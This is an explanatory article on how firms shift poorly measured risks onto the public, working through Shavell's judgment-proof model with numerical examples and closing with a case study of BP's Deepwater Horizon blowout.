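# Risk externalization by firms when the hazard is poorly characterized

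## What it means to shift an unmeasured risk onto the public

Risk externalization means keeping the gains from a risky activity while other people bear part of the possible loss. An oil company that drills in deep water keeps the revenue from the well. If the well blows out, fishermen, coastal towns and taxpayers may lose far more than the company pays through lawsuits, fines and cleanup bills. The company has no financial reason to count losses it will never pay for when it sets its safety budget or decides whether to drill.

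The problem is harder with new technologies because when nobody has measured how likely or how large a loss is, the public cannot tell how much risk it carries, and the firm can sincerely believe that the risk is very small. The current debate concerns frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) finds several familiar distortions of safety incentives in that industry, above all for catastrophic risks.

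### External costs and the law of accidents

An external cost is a cost that falls on someone other than the person whose decision causes it. If a waste site leaks small amounts of toxins, the neighbours' health and property values suffer, but the loss doesn't appear in the owner's accounts. An accident may never happen, so economists use the expected loss, which is the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss it would cause. A 1% yearly chance of a $100 million fire is an expected loss of $1 million a year.

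Courts push some of these costs back onto the firm through liability, the legal duty to pay damages for harm. Under negligence, a firm pays only if it took less than reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays for the harm it caused even if it was careful. The choice of rule matters even for firms with plenty of money, because a careful firm under negligence pays nothing for the accidents that still happen. It may therefore expand a dangerous business further than it would if it had to cover them.

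Under negligence, a court also has more to decide, because it must determine what reasonable care would have been. American lawyers often use the Hand formula, from Judge Learned Hand's 1947 opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing*, under which a defendant is negligent if the precaution it skipped would have cost less than the probability of the harm times its size. *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on liability for AI systems, describes estimates of these quantities as typically speculative and proposes taking them from the systems' own internal risk assessments.

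Either rule works only on a defendant who can pay. A firm is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages a court could hold it liable for. Some lawyers reserve the term for people with no assets, but *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) applies it to any shortfall, which is the useful sense here. Even a company worth billions is judgment-proof if it causes a large enough disaster. Shavell's examples include oil spills, releases of radioactive material and drugs with bad side effects.

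Moral hazard is taking less care because someone else will bear the loss. In the usual example, a person with $80,000 of insurance who faces a $100,000 claim has only $20,000 of his own money at stake. A judgment-proof firm is in much the same position without having bought a policy, because its victims bear any losses above its assets and receive no premium for doing so.

### Known odds and unknown odds

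In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. His example of risk is bottles bursting in a champagne cellar. No one knows which bottles will burst, but a nearly constant share do, so the producer treats the breakage as a production cost and customers pay for it in the price. Fire insurance works in a similar way. An owner cannot tell whether his building will burn, but an insurer covering thousands of buildings can predict its total losses fairly well and spread them across premiums.

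This only works if there are many similar cases to count. Under uncertainty there usually aren't, because the situation is, in Knight's words, "in a high degree unique." A manufacturer considering enlarging his factory cannot look up the failure rate of that decision. Knight thought the difference was one of degree, with well-documented life and fire hazards near one end and one-off judgments near the other. A hazard can therefore move towards the measurable end as records build up.

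People still act when the odds are unknown. Knight observed that someone facing a single decision turns his opinion into a rough probability and treats it like any other probability. He also thought that people believe too readily in their own luck, especially when the outcome depends on their own judgment. That describes a firm that has designed a new and dangerous process. It goes ahead on its own estimate, and outsiders have no accident record they could use to correct it.

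A hazard is poorly characterized when nobody has measured its probability, size or mechanism well enough to price it. A hazard may have one of these gaps without the others.

The probability of a rare disaster is hard to measure because a decade without one barely helps an observer tell a safer plant from a riskier one. A plant with a 1% yearly chance of disaster has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one, and a plant ten times safer has about a 99% chance.

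The size of the harm may be unknown even when everyone agrees that an accident is possible, because the damage depends on how far it spreads and how long it lasts. If a firm does not understand the mechanism by which its activity causes harm, it cannot know which precautions work. Not knowing the mechanism also puts victims at a disadvantage, since they usually have to prove what caused their injury. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) lists the technical difficulty of proving causation and fault among the barriers facing people harmed by AI legal services, many of whose providers are young companies with little money.

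### Shavell's judgment-proof model

Steven Shavell's model shows how limited assets change the amount a firm spends on safety. Let x be the firm's yearly safety spending and p(x) the chance of an accident in that year. More spending lowers the chance, but each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. Let H be the harm if the accident happens. The total cost to society is what the firm spends on safety plus the expected harm:

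x + p(x)·H

The efficient level of care is the x that minimizes this sum. Some chance of an accident remains at that level, because beyond some point another dollar spent on safety prevents less than a dollar of expected harm.

Now put the firm under strict liability and let A be its assets. It cannot pay more than it has, so it looks for the x that minimizes a different sum:

x + p(x)·min(H, A)

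The term min(H, A) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. The simple version above applies to an injurer who cares only about average gains and losses, and *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) uses this form. Shavell's 1986 paper is more general and also covers people who dislike risk.

If a firm's assets, A, are at least as large as the harm, H, the firm bears the full loss and chooses the efficient level of care by itself. If A is smaller, the firm treats the accident as a loss of A and ignores the rest. In the 1986 paper's illustration, a person with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. Care falls as assets fall, and below some level of assets the injurer takes no care. He may also take up activities he should avoid, because he doesn't bear their full cost. Trout reports that studies of environmental liabilities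 have found strong evidence of this effect.

### An example with a $20 billion harm

Suppose that a firm's activity could cause an accident with $20 billion of harm. The figures are invented, but the steps are the same for any others. With no safety spending, the chance of the accident is 1% a year. With spending of x million dollars a year, it is

p(x) = 1% × e^(−x/20)

where e is the constant 2.718. Every extra $13.9 million a year cuts the chance in half, and every extra $46.1 million cuts it to a tenth.

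With no safety spending, the expected harm is 1% of $20 billion, or $200 million a year. If x is yearly safety spending, the total yearly cost in millions of dollars is x + 200·e^(−x/20). One more dollar of safety spending reduces expected harm by 10·e^(−x/20) dollars, so the first dollar saves $10. To minimize total cost, society would spend until the last dollar saves exactly $1, which happens when e^(−x/20) = 1/10. This gives x = 20 × ln 10, or $46.1 million a year, and lowers the yearly chance of the accident to 0.1%.

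A firm with $5 billion of assets can lose no more than that in the accident. If it spends nothing on safety, the chance of the accident is 1% and its expected loss is $50 million. It therefore chooses its safety spending, x million dollars, to minimize x + 50·e^(−x/20). The first dollar saves it $2.50, and it stops when another dollar would save it only $1, at x = 20 × ln 2.5, or $18.3 million. The chance of the accident is then 0.4%, four times the efficient figure.

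A firm with $1 billion of assets minimizes x + 10·e^(−x/20), where x is its safety spending in millions of dollars. The first dollar it spends on safety saves it only 50 cents in expected losses, and later dollars save less, so it spends nothing and the chance of harm stays at 1%.

| Firm's assets | Safety spending a year | Yearly chance of accident | Expected payment by firm | Expected loss left with victims | Total yearly cost to society |
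|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion or more | $46.1 million | 0.1% | $20 million | $0 | $66.1 million |
| $5 billion | $18.3 million | 0.4% | $20 million | $60 million | $98.3 million |
| $1 billion | $0 | 1% | $10 million | $190 million | $200 million |

With these numbers, a firm starts spending on safety only when its assets pass $2 billion. The column for the firm's expected payment, the one its accountants would care about, shows $20 million both for the firm that can pay in full and for the firm that leaves three quarters of the harm to others, so nobody could find the shifted risk by looking at the firm's expected legal bill.

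The table also shows why the $1 billion firm is too eager to be in this business. Its own accident cost is $10 million a year, so a yearly profit of $11 million before accident costs makes the activity worthwhile for the firm, even though society loses $200 million a year from it on average.

A negligence rule would do somewhat better if the court knew that reasonable care meant spending $46.1 million, because a firm that spent that much would owe nothing. The $5 billion firm would still spend less, since its safety spending and expected damages would then total $38.3 million. Any firm with more than about $7.4 billion would comply, even though a firm at that threshold could pay for barely a third of the harm. Shavell proves that, in general, negligence produces efficient care at lower asset levels than strict liability does. But the court has no reliable way to find the right standard of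 care for a poorly characterized hazard.

### When the numbers in the example are unknown

The example has a figure for each thing that can go unmeasured. The probability is 1%, the size is $20 billion, and the 20 in the exponent represents the mechanism, since it determines how much protection a dollar buys. Changing these figures one at a time shows the effect of not knowing each one.

If the starting probability is really 10%, efficient spending doubles to $92.1 million a year, and if it is 0.1%, efficient spending falls to zero. Engineers whose estimates differ by a factor of ten in either direction therefore disagree about whether the firm should have a large safety programme or none.

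If the harm is $200 billion, efficient spending again rises to $92.1 million. The $5 billion firm still spends $18.3 million, because it loses its $5 billion whether the disaster costs $20 billion or $200 billion, so it gains nothing by finding out which figure is right. Judgment-proof firms are thus poor candidates for measuring the worst case, even though they often know the most about the technology.

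If the mechanism is less well understood than the firm thinks, and safety spending is only a quarter as effective, the efficient amount of spending rises to $73.3 million. The $5 billion firm then spends nothing, because a dollar of safety spending now saves it less than a dollar.

### What the model leaves out

The firm in the model considers only its present assets. Real firms have other reasons to be careful, and some to be careless.

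Owners who go bankrupt lose their future profits as well as their present assets. In the example, a $5 billion firm that would also lose future profits worth $5 billion behaves like a $10 billion firm and spends $32.2 million. Trout draws here on the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, who find that the effect depends on what threatens the firm. A firm threatened mainly by a lawsuit may take even more than efficient care, while one threatened mainly by poor sales saves money on safety and may take less care than the basic model predicts.

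Reputation is a weaker safeguard when the victims are outsiders. Buyers who know a product is dangerous can refuse to buy it or pay less for it, but people living near a plant can't put that pressure on the firm. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that firms which broke environmental laws lost market value, but only by about as much as the legal penalties cost them, so reputation explained little of the loss. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis with newer data and again found no significant reputational loss on average. A $20 billion disaster might well differ from the violations in these samples.

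Managers' careers are also shorter than the interval between disasters. A manager who runs the $5 billion firm for five years and cancels its whole safety budget adds about $92 million to profits over that time, while raising the chance of an accident during his tenure from 2% to 5%. If his bonus depends on profit, he has an incentive to make the cut. The prospect of prison is a deterrent, and Shavell notes that it can influence even people whose assets are too small for financial penalties to deter them.

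Fines imposed after an accident are a limited deterrent because they draw on the same assets as the damages. A further $2 billion penalty makes no difference to a firm that is worth $1 billion and already owes $20 billion. Fining the firm for poor safety before an accident does change its incentives, but the regulator must know what good safety looks like.

In the model, safety effort also does not use up the firm's money. If it does, each dollar spent on care is a dollar the firm might otherwise have paid in damages, so care becomes slightly cheaper for the firm. Shavell notes that this effect matters less when accidents are rarer. In the example, it raises the $5 billion firm's spending by less than $10,000 a year.

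Finally, A is fixed in the formula, but in practice it is the amount courts can reach, and Shavell points out that firms can sometimes shield assets from liability. A firm with $5 billion on its balance sheet may then choose its safety budget as if it had $1 billion.

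## How to trace the costs a firm can leave to others

To find out how much of an accident's cost a firm would bear, an analyst can choose a specific accident, estimate the total harm, and trace each part of the cost to whoever would bear it. The owners' share is their stake, and victims, customers, suppliers or taxpayers bear the rest.

In the $20 billion example, a firm with a stake of S billion dollars spends 20 × ln(S/2) million dollars a year on safety if S is greater than 2, and nothing otherwise. A firm can leave costs to others in six ways. Five reduce its stake, and the sixth, not testing, keeps the danger hidden.

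### Too few assets, or assets in another company

The analyst first needs to know which company the victims would sue. Limited liability means that shareholders can lose what they invested but do not owe the company's debts, and it usually protects a parent company in the same way. If a group worth $100 billion runs its most dangerous plant through a subsidiary worth $1 billion, a court will normally limit victims to the subsidiary's $1 billion. A court can "pierce the corporate veil" and hold the owner liable if the owner has abused the company form, for example to commit fraud.

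The evidence, mostly in public filings, includes the name of the company on the operating permit, that company's own accounts (not the group's), any guarantee from its parent, and any recent dividends or asset transfers out of the company. Loans from the parent also matter if the company's property secures them, because a secured lender usually collects before accident victims do.

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) argue in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* that when a hazard causes disease many years after exposure, the large eventual damages give a firm a reason to avoid paying, and the long delay gives it time to arrange this. One method is to stop doing the dangerous task and leave it to a small separate company. They tested the idea with a regression on the entry of small firms into the US economy between 1967 and 1980, a period that included a change in liability rules in the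 early 1970s. They link the changing rules to substantial changes in the rate at which small corporations entered risky sectors.

Entry figures cannot show why anyone founded a particular company, and a small firm may enter a risky trade because it can do the work more cheaply. In *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, Alberini and Austin (2002) compared American states whose hazardous-waste laws imposed strict liability at different times, and found that strict liability made pollution releases rarer and less severe. Small firms may have specialized in riskier processes, but there were not necessarily more of them.

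The best evidence on subsidiaries comes from *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel 2021), which studies a court ruling on Superfund, the 1980 US law that makes the owners and operators of toxic sites pay for cleanup. Courts in seven of the eleven regional circuits had used broad tests, holding parent companies liable if they controlled the subsidiary or sometimes if they merely could have. Courts in the other four required plaintiffs to pierce the corporate veil. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected the broad tests and held that a parent was liable only if a court pierced the veil or if the parent had itself operated the polluting facility.

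The ruling gave many parent companies new protection in seven circuits and changed little in the other four, so Akey and Appel could compare plants in the two groups before and after it. Their data cover 6,953 parents from 1994 to 2003, with an average of 2.8 plants each. They compared each plant with others that had the same parent and with others that used the same chemicals. In the five years after the ruling, plants in the seven circuits put 5–9% more toxic material into the ground than the comparison plants.

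The plants made 15–17% fewer changes to equipment and processes to reduce pollution, without producing more or hiring more people. Their use of cheaper measures, such as better record-keeping, did not change. The effect was concentrated in the less solvent subsidiaries, where the parent's protection was most likely to matter. This is close to a direct test of the judgment-proof model, although it measures routine pollution, not rare disasters. Other environmental rules still applied to the plants, so the 5–9% figure does not estimate what would happen if liability were the only restraint.

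Weaker evidence points the same way. According to the Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries*, each extra layer in a corporate group was associated with 39% more toxic emissions. The layers may not be the cause, since groups with more of them may also make dirtier products.

Poor measurement of the hazard makes it easier for a firm to shift costs this way, because nobody can say how much money the subsidiary ought to hold. A regulator who knows that a plant could do $20 billion of harm has grounds to object to an operator worth $1 billion. Without an estimate, the regulator has no figure for the permit's capital requirement.

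### A legal limit on damages

A liability cap works like a shortage of assets. If a statute limits damages to $5 billion, a firm worth $20 billion can lose only as much in damages as a firm worth $5 billion, so it spends the same $18.3 million on safety.

The analyst should check the statute and the operating licence for the amount of the liability cap, the losses it covers, its exceptions, and who pays for losses above it. A cap that covers lost income may not cover cleanup costs. Some caps do not apply after gross negligence or a breach of safety rules, so they protect careless firms much less. The analyst should also check when the cap was set, since 3% yearly inflation halves the real value of a fixed amount in about 23 years.

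Legislators tend to set liability caps with past accidents in mind. If the worst case would cost $20 billion, a $5 billion cap leaves others with 75% of the loss, and if it would cost $200 billion, the same cap leaves them with 97.5%. Exceptions for gross negligence are also harder to invoke when the hazard is new, because lawyers must first establish what careful practice would have been.

### Harm that victims cannot prove

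In an American injury case, the victim normally has to show that the defendant's activity more likely than not caused the harm, meaning a probability above 50%. Suppose that 100 people in a town would get a certain cancer anyway, and a chemical causes 50 more people to get it. If doctors cannot tell which of the 150 patients the chemical made ill, the probability that it caused any one patient's cancer is one third. On that evidence all 150 lose their lawsuits, and the firm pays nothing for 50 cancers. If the chemical had caused 110 extra cancers, the probability would be 52% and all 210 patients could win.

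Courts differ in how strictly they apply the test. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, reports that some accept a statistical judgment, while others want evidence about the particular patient or demand studies of exposed human populations. All require some scientific research showing that the product can cause that kind of injury. Victims have a better chance when the injury appears at once, or when the disease is very rare and has one known cause.

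An analyst should check whether anyone measured health or pollution before the activity began, how long the harm takes to appear, and how many other sources could have caused it. Records that connect an event to the firm are useful only if the firm keeps them long enough. The size of each person's loss also matters, because few people will hire a lawyer and scientific experts over a $500 loss.

If victims could prove only a quarter of the harm in the $20 billion example, even a firm able to pay for all of it would stand to lose just $5 billion. When scientists do not understand how an activity causes harm, victims may be able to prove much less than a quarter.

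### Contracts that move liability to customers or suppliers

A firm can ask its customers for an indemnity, which is a promise to repay any damages the firm owes to outsiders. It can also make customers give up their own right to sue. Or it can buy a dangerous component or service from a supplier, so that if an accident happens, the supplier will have caused it. In the summary of a research grant on hazardous industries, Rausser describes large firms that respond to liability by using suppliers in this way and says the suppliers typically have too little capital.

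Contracts that shift liability to the customer can be sensible. A customer who controls the danger, understands it and can pay for an accident has good reason to take care, and will want a lower price in return for accepting the liability. If any of these conditions fails, the contract moves the risk away from the people who could have prevented the harm, or onto someone who cannot pay for it.

The analyst needs the firm's standard terms and the accounts and insurance policies of whoever accepts the liability. It also helps to know which party can change the dangerous design or stop the operation. A clause that every customer must accept without negotiation is more suspect than one a large customer bargained over. When the hazard is unmeasured, neither party knows what the clause is worth, and a customer may accept a liability worth millions without getting a discount.

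### A rescue the firm expects from the state

Trout uses the term charity hazard for the loss of caution that comes from expecting a government bailout or subsidy. In the example, if the owners of a $20 billion firm think there is an even chance that the state will restore everything they lose, their expected stake is $10 billion, and they spend $32.2 million a year on safety instead of $46.1 million.

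A firm has less to lose when the state forgives its debts, takes over its liabilities or keeps its shares from becoming worthless, so the analyst should find out how earlier rescues in the same industry treated shareholders and lenders. Public compensation for victims does not reduce the firm's potential loss if the state recovers the cost from the firm.

Governments seldom promise a rescue in writing, but a firm that borrows more cheaply than its own finances justify may have creditors who expect the state to step in. Credit-rating agencies sometimes publish how much of a rating comes from expected government support. Another clue is whether the public could do without the firm's service for a month.

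A larger disaster makes a rescue more likely, since more people need the firm to survive so that it can pay them. If nobody has measured the possible loss, officials cannot decide in advance how much of it they would cover, and in an emergency they may not know whether the firm's failure would cause other firms to fail.

### Tests that the firm does not run

Liability can give a firm a reason to find out how dangerous its activity is. Suppose the firm in the example thinks the starting chance of an accident is equally likely to be 1% or 0.1%, and a study would settle which. Without the study, a firm able to pay for all the harm spends $34.1 million a year on safety, and its total expected cost is $54.1 million. With the study, it spends $46.1 million if the chance is 1% and nothing if it is 0.1%, and its total expected cost averages $43.0 million. The study is worth $11.1 million a year to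 the firm and the same amount to society, because the firm bears the whole cost of an accident.

*Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) gives the general result. Strict liability leads a firm to gather the right amount of information because the firm pays whether or not it knew of the danger. Under negligence, the outcome depends on whether the court judges only the firm's precautions or also its decision to investigate. If the firm can defend itself by saying it did not know of the danger, it has less reason to investigate.

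This result assumes that the firm can pay. With $5 billion of assets, the same study is worth only $4.7 million a year to the firm, and with $1 billion it is worth nothing, because the firm would spend nothing on safety whatever the study showed.

Insurance can further weaken the incentive to learn about a hazard. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) models a cautious injurer that can learn its risk for free but may still prefer not to. It can buy cover priced at the average risk if it stays ignorant, but faces a much higher cost if it learns that its activity is dangerous. The chance of that higher cost can outweigh the benefit of choosing better precautions.

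Wagner objects to a different assumption, that victims can win their cases without the firm's own research. For products that cause illness decades later, the manufacturer is often the only party likely to do the necessary studies. A firm may therefore never face a successful claim if it avoids tests that could produce evidence against it.

Suppose the harm in the example is a slow illness, and victims have a 10% chance of proving its cause without the study but are certain to prove it with the study. A firm able to pay all damages then has an expected cost of $11 million a year if it stays ignorant and $43.0 million if it does the study, so not knowing saves it $32 million a year. Society bears $110 million of expected harm a year, compared with a total cost of $43.0 million if the firm does the study.

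Wagner's main evidence comes from a 1984 report by the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body. The report found no toxicity information for about 80% of the estimated 48,523 largely unregulated chemicals on the US market. At least a partial assessment of the danger was possible for 94% of pesticides and 92% of drugs, which generally needed testing before sale, but for only about 10% of the unregulated chemicals. Those produced in large quantities were no better tested than the others.

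Cost does not fully explain why ordinary chemicals were tested less than drugs and pesticides. An initial screening took only one or two laboratory tests, although a study of whether a chemical caused cancer or birth defects cost $300,000 to $700,000 in 1982. Makers of drugs and pesticides also have more reason to test, because their products are designed to affect living things. Even so, the difference suggests that much of the ignorance about ordinary chemicals arose because no one required testing, not because of the limits of science.

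Doing some testing may be worse for a manufacturer than doing none. Wagner (2004) notes that a company reporting a bad result could expect the regulator to demand more tests or restrict its product. Some courts protected firms whose research matched the best scientific practice, but a firm that fell slightly short could lose that protection and have its own findings used against it in court. Wagner also argues that firms with a lot at stake will spend money to discredit research done by others.

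An analyst can list the tests that regulated firms run on comparable hazards and see which are missing for the firm's product. Studies the firm started and then stopped are also informative, as are contracts that let it block outside researchers from publishing. The analyst should then compare the cost of each missing test with the firm's yearly sales of the product.

### Adding up the bill

The routes overlap, so the analyst cannot just add their effects. Suppose a group worth $30 billion has a subsidiary worth $5 billion that causes the $20 billion accident. Victims can prove $15 billion of the harm. Customers have promised to reimburse $3 billion of damages, and the state is expected to restore $2 billion to the owners to keep the plant running.

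| Who bears the loss | Amount | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | $12 billion | They cannot prove $5 billion, and the subsidiary cannot pay another $7 billion |
| Customers | $3 billion | They signed indemnities |
| Taxpayers | $2 billion | The state rescues the subsidiary |
| Owners | $3 billion | They lose the subsidiary's $5 billion but recover $2 billion |

With a stake of $3 billion, the firm spends $8.1 million a year on safety, and the yearly chance of an accident is 0.67%. A reform has little effect on safety unless it changes the limit that keeps the stake low. Helping victims prove the remaining $5 billion would not change the owners' stake, because the claims already exceed what the subsidiary has. Making the parent liable, with no rescue, would raise the group's loss to $12 billion and its safety spending to $35.8 million a year.

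### Deliberate shifting and honest error

A firm may neglect safety because it expects others to pay for the harm, or because it sincerely thinks the danger is small. In the $20 billion example, suppose a firm with ample assets believes the starting chance of harm is 0.1% a year when it is really 1%. It expects $20 million of harm a year, and its first dollar of safety spending appears to save exactly one dollar. It sees no gain from spending, so it leaves the true chance at 1%.

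The firm would pay its victims in full, so they would not bear the financial loss. But the accident is ten times as likely as it should be, the total cost is $200 million a year instead of $66.1 million, and damages do not bring back anyone the accident kills. Excessive optimism is therefore a problem even when a firm is solvent. A firm that is both short of assets and too optimistic combines the two problems, as this table of yearly safety spending shows.

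| Firm's assets | Believes 1% (correct) | Believes 0.5% | Believes 0.25% | Believes 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $46.1 million | $32.2 million | $18.3 million | $0 |
| $5 billion | $18.3 million | $4.5 million | $0 | $0 |
| $1 billion | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Safety spending alone cannot show whether a firm is deliberately shifting costs or underestimating the hazard. A solvent firm that underestimates the chance of harm fourfold spends the same $18.3 million as a $5 billion firm that estimates it correctly. Private risk estimates higher than the ones the firm gives to regulators or insurers suggest deliberate shifting, and so does a transfer of assets soon after a bad test result. An honest mistake is more plausible if independent experts with nothing to gain made it too.

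It also matters whether a test could have corrected the mistake. Wagner separates uncertainty that a reasonable investment would remove from uncertainty that science cannot resolve. Researchers would need about six million rodents to show with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million. Nobody can blame a manufacturer for skipping that experiment, but skipping a basic screening test is harder to excuse.

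Organizations can also make mistakes that no individual chose. Wagner cites George Eads and Peter Reuter's study of nine companies, which found that responsibility for a product's design was split among many teams, so managers could wrongly assume that someone else had tested its safety. Trout discusses another source of error, the winner's curse, in which several competing firms estimate the same unknown danger and the most optimistic one is the most likely to go ahead.

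A larger stake helps deter a firm from deliberately shifting risk but may do nothing if the firm is confident and wrong about the hazard. The firm that thought 1% and 0.1% equally likely would pay up to $11.1 million a year for a study. A firm certain of the 0.1% figure would pay nothing, so someone outside the firm has to produce or demand the evidence.

### Checklist for one firm and one accident

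1. Describe the accident and write down a low, a middle and a high estimate of the harm.
2. Name the company that victims would sue, and work through the six routes below.
3. Record how much of the harm the owners, victims, customers, suppliers and taxpayers would each bear.
4. Repeat the exercise with ten times the harm, and again with ten times the firm's own estimate of the chance.
5. Find the limit that holds the owners' stake down, and check that any proposed reform changes it.

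| Route | Evidence to collect | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Assets too small or elsewhere | Operator's own accounts, parent guarantees, dividends, secured loans | A rich group runs the hazard through a poor subsidiary |
| Liability cap | Statute, licence, exceptions, date of last increase | Lawmakers set the cap without a worst-case estimate |
| Harm that victims cannot prove | Baseline measurements, exposure records, other possible causes | Illness appears decades later and has many causes |
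| Contracts | Indemnities, waivers, finances of customers and suppliers | The party accepting liability cannot pay or cannot control the danger |
| Expected state rescue | Past rescues, borrowing costs, dependence on the service | Earlier rescues protected shareholders |
| Missing tests | Tests on comparable products, cancelled studies, limits on outside research | The firm skipped a cheap test that could have shown serious harm |

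## Deepwater Horizon: an oil company that could pay

On April 20, 2010, gas from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that BP leased from the contractor Transocean. Eleven workers died and the rig sank. Oil then flowed from the seabed, about 5,000 feet down, for 87 days. According to the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management's *Oil Spill Discussion in Appendix A*, about 4.9 million barrels escaped.

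BP made a profit of $16.6 billion the year before the Deepwater Horizon spill and had about $100 billion in shareholders' equity. It was among the companies drilling in the Gulf least likely to be judgment-proof, so the case is a test of what happens when a firm can pay but the hazard is poorly characterized.

### What nobody had measured before April 2010

A blowout is an uncontrolled flow of oil or gas from a well. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), the federal agency that leased offshore tracts and regulated drilling on them, estimated in 2000 that 7 blowouts occurred for every 1,000 wells started. Most were small, and a later MMS review found that only 21% spilled any oil or drilling fluid. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Report Regarding the Minerals Management Service's National Environmental Policy Act Policies* (2010) recounts these estimates, none of which gave the probability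 of a very large spill in deep water.

Companies started 901 Gulf wells in more than 1,000 feet of water between 1971 and 1995 without a major blowout. Even if the true chance of one had been 1 in 300 per well, a record that clean would have occurred about 5% of the time. After Macondo, the record was one such blowout in 3,754 deepwater wells, which is consistent with a true chance anywhere from about 1 in 670 to 1 in 150,000 per well.

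The last defence against a blowout was the blowout preventer, a 400-ton stack of valves on the seabed with blades meant to cut the drill pipe and seal the well. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Board Approves Final Report Finding Deepwater Horizon Blowout Preventer Failed* (2014) attributes its failure to buckled drill pipe, an effect the industry was still largely unaware of four years later. Mufson (2014) reported in *New report on BP oil spill points to faulty blowout preventer procedures* that the Board thought the blades probably did close that night, contrary to some other investigations, but punctured the off-centre pipe instead of sealing the well.

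No one knew how to stop a flow at that depth quickly, either. IADC's *Oil Spill Response and Containment*, a page from the drilling contractors' trade association, lists closing the blowout preventer as the industry's only proven option for rapid containment. MMS had worried about this in 2000, estimating that regaining control of a deepwater well could take 60 to 120 days. BP capped the well on day 87, within that range, but did not plug it through a relief well until September 19.

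### How a large spill became a small one on paper

American law requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions. MMS did most of these studies for whole leasing programmes and relied on them when it approved individual wells. In two studies from April 2007, it concluded that oil from a deepwater spill would break down before reaching shore and have a "minimal" effect on wildlife. It based this conclusion on spills in US waters since 1964, the distance from land, the warm water and the expected cleanup. The large spills it analysed were of more than 1,000 and more than 10,000 barrels.

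When BP submitted its plan for Macondo in 2009, MMS used a categorical exclusion, which lets an agency skip a new study for a type of activity that normally does little harm. MMS reviewers checked for shipwrecks and marine sanctuaries but did not analyse a blowout, because earlier studies had covered spills. The exclusion dated from 1986, when the industry had drilled about a tenth as many deepwater wells as it had by 2010.

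BP's own plan projected a worst case of 162,000 barrels a day, and MMS thought it might take 60 to 120 days to regain control. Multiplying the two gives 10 to 19 million barrels, two to four times what escaped. The total from such a spill would be lower, since the flow weakens as a reservoir empties. The government had both estimates, but its environmental reviews did not combine them.

BP also claimed that it could handle a spill of 300,000 barrels a day. Federal scientists later estimated that skimming and burning removed about 8% of the Macondo oil, or roughly 4,500 barrels a day. MMS had approved BP's response plan, which press coverage quoted in emptywheel's *Sheldon Whitehouse Lists the NEPA Exclusions* (2010) describes as a 582-page document that listed walruses among the animals at risk in the Gulf and contained nothing on how to react to an uncontrolled deepwater well.

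Oil & Gas Journal's *Offshore NEPA review* argues in partial defence that the earlier reviews had studied Macondo plenty, but it concedes that the exclusion was out of date and that BP's assurance was wrong. In 2000, MMS staff had recommended further research on deepwater blowouts, but the agency decided that none of it was important enough to delay drilling.

### Decisions that saved time

By April 2010 the well was late and over budget, and the rig and its support services cost about $1 million a day. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which President Obama set up, covers the engineering decisions in its chapter *The Macondo Well and the Blowout*.

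On April 9, drilling fluid began leaking into cracked rock near the bottom of the well. BP then had to choose between two kinds of steel lining. A "long string" would run in one piece from the seabed to the oil, while a "liner" was a shorter pipe hung from the existing lining. The liner was easier to cement but more complicated, and BP had estimated that it would cost $7 million to $10 million more. When computer models suggested that the crew could not reliably cement a long string, the engineers switched to a liner. Others at BP resisted, an in-house expert corrected some of the models' inputs, and the engineers switched back to the long string.

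The next argument was about centralizers, which hold the pipe in the middle of the hole so that cement flows evenly around it. The original design called for at least 16, but the supplier had only six of the type BP preferred. An engineer from Halliburton, the cementing contractor, ran simulations showing that six were too few. BP flew 15 more to the rig. John Guide, who led BP's well team, objected that they were the wrong design, that parts might come off inside the well, and that fitting them would take ten hours. A colleague wrote that Guide was "right on the risk/reward equation", and BP used six.

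Guide's objection was partly about safety, and investigators never established that the missing centralizers caused the cement to fail. BP also sent home a contractor's crew that could have tested the cement, and on the last day the people on the rig misread a pressure test that showed the well was not sealed.

Any savings went to the leaseholders: BP with 65%, the American company Anadarko with 25%, and MOEX, a subsidiary of the Japanese group Mitsui, with 10%. The rig's crew risked their lives, and people in fishing and tourism along the coast risked their incomes.

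Ten hours of rig time cost about $420,000. If a disaster costs the leaseholders $60 billion, roughly what BP paid, they gain from a ten-hour delay as long as it lowers the chance of a disaster by more than about 1 in 140,000. At a rate of one disaster in 3,754 wells, that is about 3% of an average well's risk. Installing the extra centralizers would have made financial sense for BP if they reduced the risk by more than that.

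### The checklist applied to Macondo

The operator was a subsidiary, BP Exploration & Production, and the parent company could have tried to leave the claims there. Instead, the parent backed the claims and, under pressure from the White House, agreed in June 2010 to set up a $20 billion fund for claimants. By late June, BP's shares had lost about half their value. No government rescued its shareholders, and BP cancelled dividends and sold assets to raise cash.

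The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 makes leaseholders strictly liable for offshore spills. They owe the full cost of cleanup, but in 2010 the Act capped other damages, such as lost fishing income, at $75 million. The cap does not apply after gross negligence or a breach of federal safety rules. BP promised to pay all legitimate claims and formally waived the cap in October 2010. The waiver may have made little difference, because in 2014 the federal judge Carl Barbier found BP grossly negligent. He assigned 67% of the fault to BP, 30% to Transocean and 3% to Halliburton.

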